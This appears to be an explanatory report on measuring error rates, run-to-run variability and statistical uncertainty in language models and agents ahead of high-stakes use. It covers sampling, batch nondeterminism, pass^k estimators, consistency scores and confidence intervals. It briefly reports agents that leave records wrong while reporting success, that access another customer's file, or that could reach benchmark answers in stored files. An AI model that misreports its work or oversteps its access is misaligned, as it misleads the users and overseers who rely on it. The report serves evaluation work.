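# Managing statistical error and variable behaviour in language models before high-stakes deployment

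## What an error rate means for a language model

A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, known as sampling, until the answer is complete. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the words "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Over many attempts, the model will continue with "all" a little under half the time, and each draw changes the probabilities for everything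 after it.

A language model can answer the same request, or prompt, correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Sampling is one cause; *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure. A tester who repeats an input can expect the same result from most ordinary software, but a single answer from a language model shows only the result of one run, meaning one complete attempt at one prompt.

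An error rate is the probability that a model's output is wrong or unwanted, for a stated kind of input and a stated way of running the model. Chance enters it twice: one prompt arrives out of the many that might have arrived, and the model then produces one of the many answers it might have produced. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the rate as a sum over every pair of a prompt *c* and a wrong response *r*:

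error rate = Σ μ(*c*) · p(*r* | *c*)

Here μ(*c*) is the probability that the prompt arrives, and p(*r* | *c*) is the probability that the model gives that response to it.

A language model's error rate depends on its mix of tasks as well as on the model itself. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. The first makes up 75% of the work, and the system succeeds at it 20% of the time. The second makes up the other 25%, and the system succeeds at it 80% of the time. Overall success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is an error rate of 65%. If the two shares were swapped, the error rate would fall to 35% with no change to the model. An error rate measured on exam questions may therefore not hold on a hospital ward.

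Developers cannot list every prompt a model will receive, so they test it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, judges whether each output is right or wrong.

### One average, two patterns of failure

A hypothetical benchmark has ten prompts, each run ten times. The table shows the results of two invented models on three of the prompts. On the other seven, each model does as well as it does on prompts 1 and 2.

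| | Model A, correct runs | Model B, correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Prompt 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All ten prompts | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Two models, A and B, are both 90% accurate. Model A fails every time on the same 10% of prompts, while Model B has a 10% chance of failing on any given prompt.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check repeat prescriptions, and each prompt stands for one kind of patient. Model A might give a wrong answer for every patient with poor kidney function. Once a pharmacist notices the pattern, the hospital can have a person check those patients' prescriptions and leave the rest to the model. Until then, the same patients get a wrong answer every month, and if the answer is the same each time, rerunning the model will not reveal the error.

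With Model B, there is no group to exclude. If the runs are independent, a patient with twelve monthly requests has a 72% chance of at least one error over the year (1 − 0.9¹²). But a second run helps a great deal, because both runs go wrong in only 1 case in 100. In another 18, one run is right and the other is wrong, so the pharmacist can review the disagreements. The two models need different safeguards, and the 90% figure doesn't help the hospital choose between them.

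Real models show both patterns. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions that arise in mortgage lending, posing each question with two different sets of documents. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got a question wrong with the first set, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong with the second as when it had got it right with the first. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors stem from false beliefs in the model and few from chance. That probably goes too far. A model that always answered nine questions in ten correctly and had a 50% chance of getting the tenth right would have a ratio of 19, even though all its errors would be due to chance. A high ratio is good evidence that failures concentrate on certain questions, but it doesn't show whether the model fails on those questions every time.

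In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2, a small and now old model, chose the same wrong option under all five phrasings of 77 out of 200 medical questions. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 items. Comparing those runs could therefore have exposed errors on at most eight items, however many the model got wrong.

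### Measuring repeated success

Testers can compare Model A and Model B on three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Testers calculate each measure for every task and then average over the tasks. Both invented models have a pass@1 of 90%. Model A also scores 90% on pass@10 and pass^10, because its result on each task never changes. Model B scores practically 100% on pass@10 and 35% on pass^10.

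The right measure depends on the use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency. A programmer who can test ten candidate repairs needs only one that works, but a patient usually gets one answer and has nobody to pick the best of ten. Consistency is also harder to achieve than one might expect. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time completes three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

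On the audit tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs. It passed at least one of eight runs on 87% of tasks and all eight on 44%. If every task had the same 69% chance of success, the model would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks. It must therefore pass many tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, which is nearer to Model A. Two other models on the same benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both passed 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none.

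In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and found that Qwen3.8-27B was much closer to Model B. It passed 51.7% of single runs and solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but solved only 11% of them in all 20 runs.

Published results often lack this information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run of the benchmark. One run per prompt is not enough to distinguish Model A from Model B.

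### Kinds of error

What counts as an error depends on what the model is for. The most familiar kind is a false statement, which researchers call a hallucination when it is plausible, though Kalai and colleagues point out that it has little in common with human hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for one co-author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as the birthday is in autumn. Getting different answers from run to run therefore doesn't show that the model is sometimes right.

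A language model's wrong answers are often real rules that don't apply, although the word "hallucination" suggests invention. *AusClinBench* traced 153 of 571 wrong answers to their probable origin. Of those 153, two-thirds gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appears in no rule. The proportions might differ among the answers that could not be classified. Still, a nurse would have more trouble spotting an outdated dose than a fabricated one.

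The second kind of error is a failed task by an agent, a model connected to tools that let it look up records, change bookings or send messages. An agent's own report is poor evidence of success. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Li and colleagues graded their tasks by inspecting the records afterwards. On average, about 80% of failures involved trouble with the tools, such as a failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. In another 10%, the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. Unlike an unfinished task, a wrong change can't be corrected until someone notices it.

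An agent can also complete its task but do something nobody wanted along the way, such as opening another customer's file. A grader that checks only the result will count that run as a success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a definition of failure has to include policy violations, unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and unsafe use of tools, regardless of the final answer. A model may therefore have a low error rate for statements, a moderate one for tasks and an unknown one for unwanted actions.

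The error rate also depends on whether abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person, counts as an error. Pan and colleagues treat it as reliable behaviour when the model lacks support for a conclusion. Most benchmarks count it as a failure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model gives 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones and abstains on 20 questions, its error rate is 30% when abstentions count as errors and 10% when only wrong answers do.

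### The model's mistakes and the uncertainty of the estimate

"Statistical error" can mean the mistakes a model makes or the gap between its measured error rate and its true one, and reports on models often confuse the two. If a model fails 10,000 times in 100,000 representative runs, its developer knows quite precisely how unreliable it is. A model that succeeds 20 times out of 20 has a much better score, but its true error rate is far less certain. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a common formula for the margin of error gives exactly zero in the second case, which does not prove that the model never fails.

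More testing reduces the uncertainty about a model's error rate but doesn't make the model more accurate. Repeating the same questions measures the model's average on those questions as precisely as the budget allows, but adds no information about questions outside the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run, and score 50 and 52. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily have reversed the order, because the choice of questions alone typically moves such a score by about five points. Developers express this kind of uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

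### High stakes and the path to release

An error rate of 1% may be excellent for film recommendations but intolerable for drug doses. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. They add that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so the average severity is hard to estimate from a modest number of tests.

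A setting is high-stakes when a mistake can do severe or irreversible harm. The danger grows when there is little chance to catch the mistake before it takes effect. A pharmacist can stop a wrong prescription at the counter, but nobody can recall a weapon after it has struck. The danger also grows with the number of decisions. A doctor who makes one mistake in 10,000 prescription renewals and handles 50 a day will make about one mistake every 200 working days. A model with the same error rate that handles 200,000 a day will make about 20 mistakes every day. A second copy of the model is not a dependable check on the first, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. For this reason, Pan and colleagues caution against simply multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents.

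Before a model is used in a high-stakes setting, its developer tests it on benchmarks and, ideally, on work that resembles the intended use. Some developers also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to look for causes of failure that the tests did not trigger. The developer reports the tests and the known risks in a system card, a document released with the model. The developer decides whether to release the model based on that evidence, and a hospital, a regulator or a defence ministry may then have to make a separate decision about a particular use.

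Either decision can be made in stages. In a staged release, the developer or operator starts with few users, or requires a person to approve each action, then gradually adds users or gives the model more independence, with a check at each step. Monitoring has to continue afterwards, because the evidence covers only the system the developer tested. When someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy, Pan and colleagues recommend that the operator document the change and retest the affected parts.

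## Why answers vary and how consistency is measured

Some of the variation between a model's answers is deliberate. Developers usually let the software draw each token at random, rather than always choose the most probable one, to make the text less predictable. Answers also vary because of the way servers do arithmetic and because users seldom word a request in exactly the same way.

### Sampling and temperature

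Developers control how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The model first gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over all tokens. *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, has an example with three candidate words. Its percentages correspond to scores of 2 for "spaceman", 1 for "toy" and 0 for "friend".

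| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the words' scores and a high one narrows them, but their order never changes. At a temperature of 0.1, "spaceman" would be drawn 99.995% of the time. The scores can't be divided by a temperature of zero, so by convention the software skips the draw at that setting and takes the token with the highest score.

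Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the model would pick it every time in only about 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰). Many of the departures would change only the wording, but some would change the meaning.

Testers can't always lower the temperature. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, Anthropic's interface rejects any setting other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Testers can measure the variation from sampling in those models but can't remove it.

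### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, the same prompt often produces different answers because of rounding. A computer stores the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

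*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero and adds them 10,000 times in shuffled order. The additions produced 102 different results, all extremely close to zero. A language model performs a vast number of such sums for every token.

Thinking Machines found that the timing of parallel calculations on graphics processors mostly doesn't explain why the order of additions changes. Engineers often blamed this timing because the chips do many calculations at once, and if each part of the chip added its result as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which part was fastest. However, the calculations that produce a language model's output normally include no step that works this way, and multiplying the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on one such chip gave exactly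 the same result each time.

The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each part of the chip can work through whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some parts would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several parts and combines the subtotals at the end. The new order changes the rounding. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers because more people were using the service the second time, though none of the other users' text enters the answer.

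Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where the model named Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, and the answers split further after that.

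The company then rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. One of these operations normally splits a 1,000-token text into as many equal parts as will keep the chip busy, for instance four parts of 250. The new version always uses parts of 256 tokens, which makes three full parts and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

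The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had done little to optimise it, so the slowdown may shrink. A laboratory that wants to reproduce a test can easily accept a run that takes 60% longer, but a company with millions of users would need many more chips. The fix guarantees repeatable answers only on the same hardware and software, because a different chip may round differently.

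Batch effects are also very uneven. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models 50 times per prompt, changing the other prompts in the batch, and recorded the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token. About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred where a token's probability was between about 10% and 90%. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If there are two candidates and rounding shifts the gap between their scores by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but 99% becomes only 99.1%. Answers therefore diverge where two continuations are nearly tied, which happens more often in long answers.

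The pattern was much the same for all four models and on four kinds of chip, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. The effect probably adds little variation at ordinary temperatures, although Fu and colleagues expect it to be noticeable there too. A draw between two equally likely words is already random, and raising one word's probability to 52.5% hardly changes that.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

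A model that always gives the same answer may always be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 45% to the correct dose of a drug and 55% to an incorrect dose. It will be right 45% of the time at temperature 1 but never at temperature zero. If the probabilities were reversed, it would always be right at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can turn a model that fails occasionally on many prompts, like Model B in the earlier example, into one that fails every time on a few, like Model A. Because temperature changes the pattern of errors, a developer who plans to release a model at temperature 1 cannot rely on tests run at temperature zero.

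A hospital study shows that a model's results can be stable but flawed. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to remove identifying details from 100 notes on children with cancer. They set the temperature to zero for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which did not accept the setting. Over five trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a combined accuracy score of 0.918, plus or minus 0.001. Yet in a representative trial it missed 211 of the 5,322 identifying details, including 61 local ones such as the hospital's abbreviation or a building name. The prompt had not told the model to treat those local details as identifying, so running it again would not have helped.

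When the researchers named four kinds of local detail in the prompt, misses fell from 61 to 13. The model also deleted more text that it should have kept, so the share of its deletions scored as justified fell from 88% to 81%. The true fall was probably smaller, because some deletions scored as needless were identifying details that the human annotators had overlooked. Changing the prompt affected the results far more than repeating it did.

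Results can also change when a prompt is reworded but still asks for the same thing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a model to rephrase each of their test tasks in five ways without altering its meaning. One of their tests was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant that can search the web and read files. The same Princeton University research group's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent that solved 47% of the tasks as originally worded and kept 69% of that accuracy after the rewording. Another agent solved 73% and kept 96% of its accuracy.

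Rewording affected most recent models less in a simulated customer service department than on the open web. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because only a few sequences of actions make sense in the simulation, while a slightly different reading of a question on the web can lead to a completely different search.

Rewording a prompt changes the model's output probabilities, even on a perfectly repeatable server, so the resulting variation isn't random in the way that sampling is. A tester who repeats one wording a hundred times will learn nothing about this variation, which matters because doctors and patients will phrase the same request in different ways.

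### Estimating consistency from repeated runs

The chance that k runs in a row succeed, pass^k, is not something a tester can observe directly. It has to come from a limited number of runs. If a model has made *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the usual estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Both formulas are based on picking *k* of the *n* recorded runs at random. With six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four. If five of the six runs succeeded, 5 of those 15 picks contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is one-third. Every pick contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

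| Successes in six runs | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power *k* makes a model look too consistent. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its true chance of four successes in a row is about 6%. A tester who runs it once and raises the result to the fourth power gets either 0% or 100%, which averages 50%. The formula for pass^k gives the right value on average when the runs are independent, but it needs at least *k* runs, so a developer can't estimate pass^10 from five runs. The estimate is also crude for a single task. In the table, one failure in six runs lowers pass^4 from 100% to 33%. Testers therefore average over many tasks, and the average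 still needs a margin of error.

### Consistency on simple tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates in a benchmark of tasks that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released it in November 2026. More than half of the 544 prompts include an image. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

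The prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that have different names, a different order of clauses or a different layout, but the same underlying task. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools and with the providers' standard sampling settings. For each family, they multiplied the four prompts' pass^4 values to estimate the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, all succeed.

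The top five models succeed on 96% to 98% of single runs, but all 16 runs succeed in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. If every run had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the drop would be much larger. A model with a 98% chance on each run would succeed on all 16 about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶), and a model with a 96% chance about 52% of the time (0.96¹⁶). The table compares this calculation with the measured results for seven of the models.

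| Model | Single run | All 16 runs, if independent | All 16 runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The measured figures are higher because failures cluster. When several errors fall in the same family, a given number of errors affects fewer families.

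Failures by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cluster on individual prompts much more than within families of four near-identical prompts. The model succeeds on 95.6% of runs. If its failures were spread evenly, all four runs on a prompt would succeed 83.5% of the time. The measured figure is 93.8%, so the model tends to fail the same prompts repeatedly. If its failures on the four prompts in a family were unrelated, all 16 runs would succeed in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴). The measured figure is only slightly higher, at 80.5%, so failing one prompt is weak evidence that the model will fail the others in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt.

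That makes it hard to exclude the cases a model gets wrong, as the pharmacist could with Model A. A model with the pattern that Kelly and colleagues found would fail on one patient and succeed on three others who look much the same. The variants may differ in some way that affects the models' answers and that nobody has yet identified.

A different company's model is not a dependable check either, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The family's other three prompts had 11 failures in total. A mistake in the answer key could produce such a lopsided result, but this family had passed a manual check. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed wrong answers from across the study, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

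Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because in practically every family at least one of the 16 runs succeeds. That is a very lenient test of ability, since a model could pass it while getting one prompt in each family wrong every time. The scores for individual prompts suggest that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, does fail some prompts consistently. Its pass@1 is 97.8%, its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%. These figures are so close that repeating a prompt must hardly ever change the outcome. The model practically always solves about 98% of the prompts and practically never solves the rest. This is almost exactly the pattern of Model A in the earlier example, though GPT-6.2 Astra is much more accurate.

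The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, is closer to Model B. It solves 83.6% of prompts at least once in four runs but only 52.6% in all four. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-run score comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest comes from prompts with mixed results.

Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers can adjust in most current models. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-run score from 63.1% to 80.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35.3% to 67.6%. Nearly all of Gemini 4 Carbon's gain came from tasks with symbols and text. Its score rose by only three points on tasks that depend mainly on looking at a picture. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, so a system that reads only text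 might do better than the overall scores suggest.

Like most benchmarks, this one counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and without those refusals its 16-run score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

There are two main objections to reading these figures as error rates for simple questions. The first is that the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel failed it at least once. The benchmark therefore collects known weak spots, and a random sample of easy questions would produce far fewer failures. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were complete, so the researchers did not select prompts based on those models' failures. But the panel consisted of their predecessors, and the newer models may well have the same weaknesses.

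The second objection is that people make mistakes on these tasks too. Four people attempted each original prompt with pen and paper, and the researchers kept only the prompts that at least three of the four solved. On those prompts, the human success rate was 90.8%, below the single-run score of each of the top 12 models. If human errors were independent, someone with that success rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figure, since each person tried each prompt once and never saw the variants.

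Still, the human errors don't explain the models' errors, because the models did about as well as before when the researchers kept only the families whose original prompt all four people had solved. The people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. A person checking a model's work may therefore catch errors that another model would miss.

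### Consistency of agents

An agent has more opportunities to vary than a model that answers a single question. A small difference early in a run can lead to a different search, a different web page and eventually a different result. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. Besides GAIA, they used τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings than they were in these tests.

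For each task, the researchers took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculated

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and then averaged over the tasks. The score is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 when four of five succeed, 0.04 when three of five succeed, and 0 for an even split. It is another way of writing 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the pass-or-fail results and 0.25 is the largest value that variance can have. Unlike pass^k, the score ignores whether the agent is any good. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

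The formula in the first draft, from February 2026, overestimated the variance and so gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same result, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Normal Tech's *New Paper*, an early account of the study by its authors, used that formula, so the scores it reported, from 30% to 75%, are too low. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.58 and 0.84 on GAIA.

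The new version slightly overstates consistency instead. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.20 on average over five runs, because chance alone sometimes produces four or five results that agree. Princeton chose the formula to describe the runs that took place. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know about future runs, which requires adjusting the scores for the number of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, solves 62.8% of the GAIA tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.60. The adjustment lowers this to 0.50, which means that two new runs at the same task would both succeed or both fail about 75% of the time. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a broader consistency score of 0.84, compared with 0.61 on GAIA.

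That broader score also covers the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The amount of computing they used on the same task also varied a good deal between runs, especially on GAIA. An agent's work is harder to audit when the agent reaches the same result by a different route each time.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy climbed steadily while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The pattern held for the newer models added in the final version of the study. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7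 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The way the score works partly explains this finding. The least accurate agent on GAIA solves 12.9% of the tasks and the most accurate solves 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The first is consistent because it nearly always fails. Weak agents therefore start with a high score and have little room to improve. The measure that matters most to a user is the chance that two runs at a task both succeed, and it has improved a great deal. Calculated from accuracy and consistency together, this chance is about 8% for the first agent and 74% for the second.

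Princeton's *Key Findings* report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The scoring formula may also explain this result, because small models fail more tasks every time and the formula counts repeated failure as consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, but argue that agents are far from perfect and that, until they are, two equally accurate agents can behave very differently. The GAIA results support this argument. One agent has an accuracy of 68.5%, just under six percentage points above GPT-5.5, and a consistency of 0.84. Its chance of completing a task twice in a row is about 64%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5, so the gap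 more than doubles when both attempts must succeed.

The evidence on agents is narrower than the evidence on simple questions because it comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software. That software also had faults. Princeton researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a stored file or on public websites, and that a missing component made them fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. Failing a task every time counts as perfect consistency. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. Their work does not cover later models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, but Claude Opus 5.5's results on the audit tasks described earlier show that inconsistency persists in newer agents.

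## How certain a test score is

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference, and a tester can calculate it from a single run.

### The standard error

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, and the tester scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one such score, meaning its average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over *n* questions has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* gives the average score and divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

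standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that gets 90% of 400 questions right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. On a large test, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 2.9 points, or about 87% to 93%, which means the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

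The formula treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Miller (2024) recommends this view in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it lets testers study the underlying skill and not just performance on those particular questions.

### Why more runs help only so much

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. One is the variance between questions, which is large when a model finds some questions much easier than others. The other is the variance between runs, which is large when the model often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, then

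variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

Running each question more times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, which reduces the variance between runs. It doesn't reduce the variance between questions, because the test still contains the same questions. Only adding more questions can reduce both.

The two invented models from earlier, both 90% accurate, are the extreme cases. All of Model A's variance is between questions, and all of Model B's is between runs. After one run on 400 questions, each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points. After ten runs, Model B's standard error falls to 0.5 points, while Model A's stays at 1.5.

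Real models can be much closer to Model A in this respect. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Most models ran at a low temperature, 0.3, so extra runs may help more at ordinary settings. On *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language teaching with 1,000 tasks and three runs per task, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance.

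Two or three runs per question are still worth doing, because a single run can't separate the two parts of the variance. But testers have to analyse the runs properly. Zhou and colleagues show that treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for judging how the model would do on new problems.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. As the earlier example of a drug dose showed, it can turn occasional failures into consistent ones. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero, the variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. The score from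 a single run is as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces that uncertainty. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The right interval depends on what the tester wants to know. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its accuracy on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

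The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so only the variance between runs matters. Model A's benchmark accuracy is 90% with no margin of error, because its results never change between runs. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 87% to 93%. A developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a standard list of cases may need only benchmark accuracy, but a hospital needs generalized accuracy because its patients will not be the ones in the test.

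Some testers now report both the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the uncertainty from variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, gives a separate interval for each.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a language model answers a question correctly depends on two quantities:

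log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

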